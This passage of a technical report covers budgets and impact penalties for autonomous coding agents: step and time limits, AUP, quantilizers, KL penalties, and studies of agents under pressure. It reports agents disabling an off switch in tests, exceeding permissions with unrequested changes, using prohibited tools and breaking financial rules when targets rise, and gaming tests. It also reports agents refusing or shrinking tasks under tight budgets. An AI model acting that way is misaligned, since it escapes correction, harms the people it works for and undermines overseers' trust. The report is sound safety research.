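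With the straight-line penalty, an agent that succeeds at 150% of its budget still gets three-quarters of the full reward, which probably explains why that method did so badly. The fixed reward of −1 makes exceeding the budget worse than failing. Agents trained with it generally kept to their budgets best, though they gave up some successes to do so. A safety-minded developer might accept that trade, since this is the only one of the four methods that always makes staying within the limit more important than completing the task.

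Before this training, the larger model completed only 37% of tasks within a limit of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19%. The better rewards improved both success within the budget and compliance with it. These gains carried over to budgets not seen in training and, for step limits, to an unfamiliar set of personal-assistant tasks. Ending training runs at the limit left a shortfall of 7.56 points, compared with 3.33 when agents could overspend for no reward, because an agent that never exceeds the limit in training can't learn from exceeding it.

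The agents adapted to tight step limits partly by doing more in each step, as the prompt advised. After training with the better rewards, the larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step with a limit of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a limit of 32. After training on success alone, it made about one. A limit of 10 steps can therefore allow about 19 app calls, and the chance of harm probably depends more on the number of calls than on the number of steps.

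None of the methods produced perfect compliance, and the researchers say that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. They also trained most of the agents only once, so small differences between the rewards may be due to chance.

Ma and colleagues trained a model to keep to limits on clock time, which it could check with a timer. They gave each model 75% of the time it had taken to answer the same questions without a limit. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time.

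| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Easier mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33 | 48 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 43 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen3-8B, after studying examples | 47 | 48 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B, after examples and reinforcement learning | 53 | 52 | 56 |

Most of the improvement came from training on examples of work done under time limits, and reinforcement learning added a little more. On competition mathematics, the share of answers that arrived on time rose by 23 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 7.

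The reward in this experiment could cause trouble for an overnight agent. A late answer earns nothing, and a correct answer within the limit earns a bonus proportional to

sin(π/2 × time used / time limit).

An agent that uses half its time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that uses all of it gets the whole bonus. This teaches the agent to use all the time it has. Extra thought may well help with a hard mathematics problem, but a coding agent trained this way would have a reason not to finish early.

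Both training studies measured success and compliance, not harm. Neither compared a budget with a detailed objective, because every agent had a task as well as a limit.

### A countdown in a commercial product

Developers can also use an advisory limit, such as the token countdown in Anthropic's task budgets, without training a model themselves. They choose the total but can't see the countdown. In June 2026 the feature was in beta on four Claude models and wasn't available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

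The countdown covers everything new that the model reads or writes, including its reasoning and tool output. It doesn't count earlier messages again when the developer's program resends them. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check a codebase for security problems. It uses 5,000 in the first turn, 6,800 in the second (including 2,800 of tool output) and 7,200 in the third, which leaves 81,000.

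When a conversation grows too long, the developer's program may replace the earlier turns with a summary. The server then has no record of what the agent spent before the summary, so the countdown returns to the full total unless the program supplies the remaining figure. Like any restart from saved state, this can undo the limit, since a budget of 100,000 tokens that resets nine times lets the agent spend a million. If the program instead keeps lowering the figure while also resending the whole conversation, the countdown falls too fast and the agent finishes too soon.

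Anthropic warns that if the budget is too small, Claude may refuse the task, drastically reduce its scope, or stop early with a partial result. Its example is a coding job of several hours with a budget of 20,000 tokens, the minimum the system accepts. A refusal may waste time but leaves the codebase unchanged, whereas a partial result could leave the code worse than before.

These warnings suggest that Claude responds more to this countdown than Ramp's agents did to their counter, but Anthropic gives no figures for how closely Claude keeps to it. The company advises developers to measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget, and to start with a limit that 99% of those tasks stay within. A limit that high would catch some runaway runs but would hardly reduce the agent's exposure on an ordinary night.

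For a hard limit on cost, Anthropic recommends combining the countdown with its cap on the length of each response. That cap doesn't limit total tokens, because an agent can make any number of requests. At 128,000 tokens per response, 50 requests could produce 6.4 million tokens. To enforce a total, the scaffold has to count tokens across requests and stop sending requests when the count reaches the limit.

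Tuesday's team could use both kinds of limit. The scaffold could end the run after eight hours, while the agent sees a countdown that reaches zero after seven and a half. That would give the agent 30 minutes to finish or undo whatever it had started, though an agent in a hurry may also cut corners. Half an hour is enough only if no single operation takes longer, so the scaffold should also refuse to start a long database migration late in the run.

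## Limits on side effects and on unusual behavior

A step limit counts every action equally, whether the agent corrects a spelling mistake or wipes a disk. A budget can instead limit how far an agent departs from a baseline. The baseline may be a state of the world, such as the codebase as it would have been without the agent, or a pattern of behavior, such as what careful programmers normally do. Both versions appeal to designers who can't list in advance everything an agent shouldn't break.

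### A price on change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline.

The number β sets how heavily an agent is penalized for the changes it makes. In one example, an agent's shortest route leads through a vase, and in another, an agent has to break eggs to make an omelette. Neither the vase nor the eggs can be mended. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the agent go around it, but the reward for an omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

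A penalty is weaker than a hard limit, because an agent will accept the penalty whenever the reward is high enough. If a flawed test score gives a large reward for a destructive shortcut, the agent may take the shortcut despite the penalty. A designer who wants the penalty to enforce a limit has to keep adjusting its size, as training programs do with Lagrange multipliers.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has already broken one has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, measures how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

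deviation = (1/N) × sum over all N states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to s, and lower if it might fail. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box to the side makes one of them unreachable, the penalty is 0.1. If pushing it into a corner, where nobody can get it out, makes six unreachable, the penalty is 0.6.

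The choice of baseline can also produce strange behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer eats it. A coding agent with this baseline might revert changes its human coworkers made.

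If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent can remove that deviation by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

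A stepwise baseline avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) combined the stepwise baseline with a broader measure of change, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). An agent's attainable utility is the most reward it could still collect from its current position. The designers may not know the correct objective, but an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary objectives will probably stay able to pursue the correct one. Breaking a factory's machines, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything.

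The designer supplies a "no-op" action, ∅, which means doing nothing, and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to Rₙ. For each one, the agent learns a Q-value, Qᵢ(s, a), which is the total future reward it could get under Rᵢ by taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values, compared with doing nothing:

penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|.

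The size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary, so the method divides the penalty by a scale, the sum of the values for doing nothing:

scale(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅).

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight on caution.

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary rewards, with values of 10, 20 and 10 if it does nothing. Walking through a vase would change them to 4, 20 and 12, for a penalty of 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. Walking around it would change them to 10, 19 and 10, for a penalty of 1. With a scale of 40 and the researchers' default λ of 0.67, the robot loses 0.134 by breaking the vase and 0.017 by avoiding it, so it goes around if the shortcut is worth only 0.05.

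The auxiliary rewards don't have to be related to the side effect being prevented. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to stop an agent in a small grid world from pushing a crate into a corner.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses in attainable utility because an agent might otherwise resist correction. An agent can't collect reward after someone switches it off, so disabling the off switch raises its attainable utility. A penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to disable the switch.

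Even so, the basic method can miss such an action if its effect comes later. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and one auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs indefinitely or shuts down.

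The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps after each option. The switch stays disabled in one case and the agent shuts down in the other, so the penalty for disabling the switch is large. Predicting these outcomes requires a model of how the world works. In tests, the version of AUP without such a model disabled the switch.

A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which at least errs on the side of inaction. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for finishing therefore equaled the scale, so the net reward was 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

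AUP can't replace an objective because it only restrains the agent. Without a task reward, doing nothing scores zero and no other action can score higher.

### Side effects in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, the simulation that Claude kept building in Ou's experiments. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so one careless move can cause changes far away. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns and nothing for leaving green patterns alone. To measure side effects, the software runs each level with and without the agent and compares where the green cells end up in the two runs.

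In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. These levels have billions of possible states, too many for the agent to learn a value for each one, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase that number. On most tasks, it spent another 3.9 million steps learning the task itself, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

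The table compares this agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy static levels | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, static levels | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns, static levels with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

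The penalty reduced side effects on every task and lowered the reward on only one. But the size of the benefit depended on the levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the table. The researchers mostly tested on the agents' training levels. Side effects tended to increase as training covered more levels, though every version of AUP tested still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty.

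They also tried a much cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the start of the level. On two of the three static tasks, this prevented more side effects than AUP did, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

One auxiliary reward worked better than four or eight, which was unexpected because adding more had helped in the earlier grid worlds. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. The penalty also lengthened episodes on the static levels with more green cells, from 472 steps to about 780, so a tight time limit might leave a careful agent's work unfinished.

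This is some of the better evidence for a coarse budget, because the experiment measured damage directly and the penalty never mentioned green cells. But every agent also had a task reward, so the penalty supplemented an objective instead of replacing one. The experiment also did not compare the penalty with a detailed objective that protected the green cells. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that such an objective would make the test trivial, because the test is meant to show whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody thought to list.

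### When doing nothing does harm

Wainwright and Eckersley warn that with the stepwise baseline, an agent driving a car might decide that the least disruptive action is to let go of the wheel. On a bend, this would cause a crash. Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) list a similar case among the open questions about these methods, along with how to define inaction outside toy environments.

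A coding agent halfway through a database migration is in the same position, because every step toward finishing the job departs from the baseline of doing nothing. Suppose instead that the agent has started a faulty cleanup script that will delete a folder in ten minutes. Canceling the script changes what would happen if the agent did nothing, so AUP penalizes the agent for preventing its own damage. A baseline in which the agent had never acted would encourage it to cancel the script, but for the same reason would also encourage it to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

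AUP can also discourage useful change. If Tuesday's agent improves the codebase so that almost any future task becomes easier, its attainable utilities rise, and AUP counts the rise as impact. Consolidation is supposed to make future tasks easier, so AUP would penalize the work that is meant to take up 80% of the night.

*Avoiding side effects by considering future tasks* proposes rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible. This reward alone would give the agent a reason to stop people from doing anything irreversible, as in the sushi example. The method therefore ignores tasks that would have become impossible under a default course of action, such as doing nothing. The paper shows that this removes the reason to interfere in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result.

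A more serious worry is that a capable agent might seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) says that it doesn't include a method that reliably prevents this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to modern AI agents and adjusts the penalty's weight during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target.

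### Office agents that do too much

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly measured side effects in language-model agents without training the agents to avoid them. It cites a finding that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases where the result of their first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. They might, for example, send the same payment twice. Attaching a label that lets the tool recognize a repeated request reduced the rate from 28% to 4%, so the best way to prevent a side effect may be to change the tool instead of the agent.

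*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized, and a program compared the agent's actions with the list. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the models also added an unrequested comment to a related internal ticket.

Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although most models completed a similar share of tasks. Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. Agents acted on them without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite an instruction to ask. For example, a model asked to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there were two might pick one and send it.

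The researchers then tried two extra rules on 115 of the harder tasks. For the preview rule, they instructed the agent to list all its intended changes before making any. For the confirmation rule, they instructed it to stop and ask before changing anything outside the company or anything the user hadn't named. Both rules are advisory behavioral budgets. The table shows percentages of runs.

| Model | Unauthorized changes: no rule | Preview | Confirmation | Goals met: no rule | Preview | Confirmation |
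|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 95.7 | 91.3 | 79.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 93.9 | 87.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3 | 13.0 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 84.3 |

Asking for confirmation prevented more than half of the unauthorized changes and, for GPT-5.4, all of those visible to people outside the company. The table understates how much the rule reduced task success, because 45 of the 115 tasks were ambiguous and the scoring counted their goals as met whatever the agent did. On the other 70, the share of goals met fell from 93% to 66% for GPT-5.4, from 90% to 67% for Kimi and from 96% to 74% for Qwen. But the test ended when the agent stopped to ask, so a real user could have let the agent finish some of these tasks by saying yes.

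These figures measure compliance with a list rather than harm, and people don't always agree on the list. Three volunteers judged 106 of the changes and reached a clear majority on only 78. The majority agreed with the program on 72 of those. Somebody also had to write the list for each task, which is close to the detailed specification a coarse budget is supposed to avoid.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

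Another kind of budget limits how unusual the agent's behavior may be. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known version, the quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as one that gives each action the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

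Suppose a programmer would be equally likely to choose any of 100 plans. With q = 10%, the agent picks at random from the ten plans with the best expected scores, so the probability of each rises from 1% to 10%. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up the results gives

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × ordinary expected cost.

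This holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the designer never thought of, no matter how badly the designer wrote the score. It is a rare case in which a single coarse number provides a guarantee.

But the guarantee weakens quickly over repeated decisions. Suppose an ordinary programmer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with each decision. The table shows the highest risk the bound allows, and the last column is the sum of the limits for single decisions.

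| q | One decision | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pure imitation) | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100% |

With q = 1%, the bound for 1,000 decisions says nothing, since no probability can exceed 100%.

Disasters that take several steps are a bigger problem, as a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* also mentions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which a programmer would take 1% of the time. A programmer would then cause the disaster in one run out of a million. If the agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, and the bad steps get the best scores, it takes all three every time. If it instead ranks whole sequences of steps and picks from the top 1%, the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, but it has to compare complete nights of work before starting.

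The same comment describes an easily computed approximation, which is to draw many samples from a trusted model and pick at random from the best of them. Even taking the best of ten samples can't raise the expected harm more than tenfold, because the chosen sample can't do more harm than all ten together. A cap on attempts therefore gives a similar guarantee, provided the attempts come from the trusted distribution.

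*When to use quantilization* explains why no other method offers the same protection with a better expected score. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as usual, that action might be the one with the hidden cost. Once the designer has capped the increase for every action, the agent gets the best expected score by raising the highest-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest. Adding a score bonus for ordinary actions doesn't work as well, because the agent may still settle on a single action whose hidden cost could be unlimited.

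Quantilizers also avoid one problem with satisficing. A satisficer might build a second AI that maximizes the score, since that would probably produce a good enough result. A quantilizer will seldom do this if the trusted distribution makes it very unlikely.

A quantilizer's behavior depends heavily on the trusted distribution. If programmers cheat on tests 1% of the time, and cheating always gets the top score, a quantilizer with q = 1% cheats every time, and one with q = 10% cheats a tenth of the time. MIRI adds that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores. *When to use quantilization* concludes that pure imitation is better if the score barely distinguishes between ordinary actions, or if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions.

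According to a comment on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Tuesday's 20% for new ideas raises another difficulty, because a new idea is by definition something that people seldom do. If the trusted distribution assigns an idea zero probability, a quantilizer can never try it, however good it might be.

### Staying close to a base model

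Developers already limit departures from ordinary behavior when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Then they train the language model to get high scores from it, with a penalty for moving away from the original, or base, model:

average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ base model).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A quantilizer caps how much more likely any action can become, but this penalty depends only on the average logarithm of the increase. A model can therefore make an action a million times more likely with only a small penalty, as long as it still takes the action rarely.

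Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this loophole matters when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the base model's answers have a 1/t² chance of mistakenly scoring above t. One answer in a million then scores above 1,000. A trained model could give such answers 1% of the time, which would raise its average score by at least 10 with only about 0.08 units of divergence from the base model. If it instead gave answers scoring above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average would still rise by about 10 or more, but the divergence would be only 0.00015 units, because the model can exploit more extreme errors less often for the same gain.

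In the second case, 99.999% of the answers are no better or worse than before, so people gain nothing from the higher score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart" after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. "Catastrophic" here means that the trained model is no better than the base model, not that it causes a disaster.

If extreme errors are exponentially rare, with a chance of e⁻ᵗ, raising the average in the same way takes about 10 units of divergence, however extreme the error. The researchers proved that relaxing the penalty makes the model better and better in such light-tailed cases, if the errors are also independent of an answer's true value and that value has no upper limit. They admit that real errors probably aren't independent.

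To find out which case applies in practice, they scored tens of thousands of random or computer-written texts with two reward models and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. A policy that used the highest-scoring text from the search 1% of the time would have had a divergence of 13.35 units and gained almost no reward. The theorem therefore identifies a possible failure that these reward models probably don't have. Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that bad policies exist, and training might not find them.

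A reward with an upper limit also closes the loophole. Monday's test score can't exceed 100%, so a coding agent can't gain an enormous score from one rare mistake. But the penalty might still not prevent ordinary cheating. If the base model cheats in 1% of runs and always gets full marks when it does, a model that always cheats differs from it by ln 100, or about 4.6 units. With a small β, the gain in score would outweigh the penalty for that difference.

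Kwa and colleagues also considered a model that answers at random but keeps only answers above a threshold score, much as a quantilizer does. If the errors in the score are independent and their tails are heavy enough, the answers it keeps become no better than ordinary ones as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's cost bound would still hold, but making q very small would add risk without benefit.

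Changing what the penalty compares may help in other cases. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and others, which shows that comparing two models' actions can be ineffective and suggests comparing how often the models reach each state of the world instead. For example, a coding agent that adds one destructive command to an ordinary night's work barely changes its actions, but it leaves the codebase in a state that would normally never occur. But this comparison has the same weakness when errors are heavy-tailed.

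Early stopping, a simpler way to keep a model near its starting point, means ending training before the model has fully maximized its proxy objective. Kwa and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others (2023) in which true performance began to fall once the model had moved too far from the base model. Suppose a coding model's score on visible tests rises from 60 to 75, 85 and 95 at successive checkpoints, while its score on hidden tests goes from 55 to 65, 62 and 40. The developers should keep the second checkpoint, which has the highest score on the hidden tests.

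To know when to stop training, developers need a second measure that they don't use as the reward. Setting a fixed number of training steps doesn't determine how far the model moves, because larger updates move it further in the same number of steps. Early stopping also doesn't limit what the finished agent does overnight.

### What the designer still has to supply

All these methods reduce caution to a single number, but the number is only part of what the designer needs.

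| Method | Number to set | What else the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Penalty weight β | A baseline, and a way to calculate which states the agent can reach |
| AUP | Penalty weight λ | A no-op action, auxiliary rewards, and a model of the world to catch delayed effects |
| Quantilizer | Fraction q | A trusted distribution and a score |
| Divergence penalty | Penalty weight β | A base model and a reward |
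| Early stopping | Number of training steps | A separate check on real performance |

Some of these requirements are far from coarse. Estimating reachability directly means considering every pair of states, which is a million pairs for a world with only 1,000 states. AUP avoids this, but in SafeLife the agent spent about a fifth of its training preparing the auxiliary reward. A company's codebase has no agreed list of states, and it affects customers whom the agent never observes.

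In exchange, the designer doesn't have to know what might go wrong, whereas a detailed objective protects only what its designer remembered to include. AUP protected green cells even though its penalty had no term for them, and a quantilizer's bound applies even to harms that nobody has thought of.

Tuesday's team could start with a much cruder limit, such as a scaffold that lets the agent change at most 30 files. This resembles the SafeLife penalty on changed cells, which prevented many side effects on static levels but failed when the world changed by itself. A codebase is close to a static level at night, when nobody else is working. The scaffold could also count only the agent's own writes, so that a colleague's late changes don't use up the limit. The count needs no model of the world or trusted distribution, but adding a comment to a file counts the same as weakening a password check,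 so the team should also make the login system read-only.

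## Corner-cutting under tight limits and agents that exceed them

Setting every limit as low as possible may not be the safest choice, because an agent that can't finish its work within a limit may skip tests or break other rules to save time. It may also find resources that the limit doesn't cover, or pass the work to other agents that each have a separate limit.

### When the work doesn't fit

Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to write a change to the code and 20 minutes to test it. In eight hours, it can write and test eight changes. If the team demands ten, the agent can deliver them only by leaving six untested:

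4 × 60 + 6 × 40 = 480 minutes.

Lowering the limit has the same effect as raising the target. If the team wants eight changes in six hours, the agent again has to leave six untested. But an agent with six hours and no target can write six changes and test them all. The shortage comes from the limit and the target together, so an experiment has to vary them separately to find out which one matters.

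### Six kinds of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether 12 language models under pressure would use tools that their instructions prohibited. In each of 979 scenarios, the agent had a task and two tools that could supposedly complete it, a safe one and a dangerous one whose harm the instructions described. The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that try to spread or preserve themselves. All the tools were simulated.

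Whenever the agent used the safe tool correctly, the software returned an error with a message that the agent was not at fault, so the agent could complete its task only by breaking the rule.

The agent then received up to 12 messages urging it to finish, each more intense than the last. The researchers tested six kinds of pressure, one per run, and built each kind from five components that they graded on a numerical scale. A message about time, for example, could mention how close the deadline was, what harm a delay would cause and how often managers would check on progress. The senders also became more senior, from automated systems to executives. The table shows one component of each kind, and the percentage of runs in which the agent used the prohibited tool at any point.

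| Pressure | Mildest setting | Strongest setting | Runs with prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline over six months away | Deadline under an hour away | 46.4% |
| Money | Revenue down 1–5% | Revenue down more than 95% | 49.0% |
| Resources | 95–99% of computing power left | Under 1% left | 48.2% |
| Self-preservation | 1–10% risk of replacement | 85–99% risk | 45.3% |
| Power | Influence over under 5% of the organization | Influence over 99.9% | 42.8% |
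| Weak oversight | Managers review 80–99% of actions | Managers review only catastrophes | 48.2% |

The models used the prohibited tool in an average of 18.6% of runs without pressure and 46.9% with it. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3, but from 3.7% to 77.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In over 99% of cases, the models correctly answered that they weren't allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain why they used it.

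All six kinds of pressure had similar effects, and offering the agent more power influenced it almost as much as giving it less time, so these results don't show that deadlines are especially dangerous. The messages about time also promised extra resources as the deadline approached, so they didn't isolate the effect of scarcity. The deadlines were only text, and an agent told it had an hour left got as many turns as one told it had six months.

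Part of the increase may come from having more chances to break the rule. An agent had at most 12 turns before the first message, but up to 156 turns over the whole run. If the risk stayed at its initial level p in each of the 13 rounds, the chance of at least one violation would be

1 − (1 − p)¹³.

For GPT-4o, which started at 4.7%, this gives 46.5%, close to the measured rate of 46.1%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it gives only 38.7%, about half the measured rate, so the messages clearly had their own effect on that model. GPT-4o's result is harder to interpret. More than 90% of its violations came immediately after a new message, but a neutral reminder to continue might also have prompted many of them, and the researchers didn't include one as a control.

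An agent also couldn't end the run by giving up. GPT-4o abandoned the task in about half of the rounds, and each time the software sent it a more intense message. A real time box would have stopped the run. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of repeated pressure to continue than to a test of an eight-hour limit. It measured dangerous choices rather than cost, but every agent had a fixed task, so it can't show how an agent with only a budget would behave.

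### The limit or the goal?

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) studied agents when a safety rule stood in the way of their task. It adapted existing tests of travel planning, web browsing and tool use, and added a medical scenario. In one case, a user had to reach Tokyo by 9:00, the rules prohibited air travel, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After trying every train, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception".

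When the researchers removed the signs of urgency, the same deadlock ended in a polite refusal. In this case, then, the blocked goal alone was not enough to cause the violation, though one example is too few to show how often urgency makes the difference.

The main experiment compared low and high pressure across all scenarios. The table shows the average percentage of rule checks that the agents passed and the percentage of goals they met. Most goals counted as met even if the agent broke a rule to achieve them. If a task was impossible within the rules, a justified refusal also counted as meeting the goal.

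| Model | Rules kept: low pressure | High pressure | Goals met: low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 | 32.2 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 | 32.8 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1 | 39.7 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 46.8 | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.5 | 60.9 | 69.0 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang describe this as strategically sacrificing safety for success, which fits GPT-4o and perhaps Llama. The other three models also met fewer goals, so at least some of their violations may have been ordinary mistakes on harder tasks.

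In the researchers' preliminary tests, agents satisfied fewer of their constraints when travel-planning runs extended beyond 50 steps or the tools were unreliable, even without added urgency. A step limit might therefore prevent some violations by ending a run before the agent loses track of its rules, even if a tight limit causes others.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026), Ling, Han and Wang separate the limit from the goal more cleanly. They gave eight models jobs such as managing investments, setting wages and pricing products, and software checked the models' actions against rules based on real regulations. In some cases the user asked the agent to break a rule, in others another person pressed it to, and in the rest the agent had only a performance objective.

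Depending on the model, 10.1% to 29.5% of the agents' actions broke a rule even when nobody asked for a violation. In one group of cases, the agent had to pursue a return without exceeding a limit on risky investments, and two models exceeded the limit more than 90% of the time. But when a user explicitly asked for the same violation, all eight models refused every time. Testing whether an agent refuses bad requests can therefore miss violations it commits to meet a target.

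Not all of these violations came from pressure. The 828 cases also covered deception, discrimination and misuse of private data, and an agent may disclose too little or use too much data out of habit, even when it has enough resources.

To isolate the effect of pressure, Ling and colleagues had agents make decisions over 30 periods and remember the earlier ones. Two groups worked under the same rules, but one group's performance target rose every ten periods while the other's stayed fixed. The table shows the average percentage of actions that broke a rule.

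| Periods | Investments, fixed target | Investments, rising target | Wages, fixed target | Wages, rising target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 21–30 | 0 | 84.0 | 0 | 43.8 |

The violations began when the target moved beyond what the rules allowed. In the wage scenario, the legal minimum was 2,320 yuan and the final target was 2,200. At that target, five models paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while three never did. In a third scenario, on pricing, raising the target did not increase any model's violations.

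In the investment and wage scenarios, the agents obeyed the rule as long as they could meet the target legally. Tightening the rule without lowering the target would also make the two conflict, but the researchers didn't test this. If agents respond the same way, a team that halves an agent's working time without reducing its workload should expect violations to rise suddenly rather than gradually.

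### If there is no target

None of these three studies included an agent without a task. The results suggest that such an agent would be under less pressure, because a time limit can't be too short if nothing has to be ready when it ends. This is an argument for Tuesday's instruction over Monday's, which may not leave the agent enough time to pass the tests honestly.

But the agent can still end up with a target in other ways. If training has taught it to pass tests, it may try to pass them even if no one asks it to. An open-ended agent also sets its own goals. At five in the morning, Tuesday's agent might decide to replace the login system and by seven be cutting corners to finish. The team could reduce this risk by forbidding large new projects late in the run.

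A minimum share reintroduces a target. An agent that still needs five novel attempts near the end of the night is much like one that still needs five sales. It can meet the quota with trivial variations or try something reckless that certainly counts as new. A maximum share of 20% for new ideas never puts the agent in this position.

Researchers could test this with four groups of agents, with or without a task and with a loose or tight time limit. Suppose the tight limit raised violations from 5% to 25% among agents with a task, but only from 5% to 6% among agents without one. The increase would then be 19 percentage points larger when agents had a goal that the limit could block. If violations rose equally in both groups, removing the task would not protect against the effects of a tight limit.

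### What reduces the violations

Jiang and Tang tried several remedies. One stated the safety rules prominently and repeatedly in the agent's instructions. Another told the agent to criticize its plan before carrying it out. A third, pressure isolation, separated planning from the rest of the agent, so the planner didn't directly encounter the urgent messages or the failed attempts. The table shows the percentage of rule checks passed under high pressure.

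| Remedy | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 46.8 | 54.5 |
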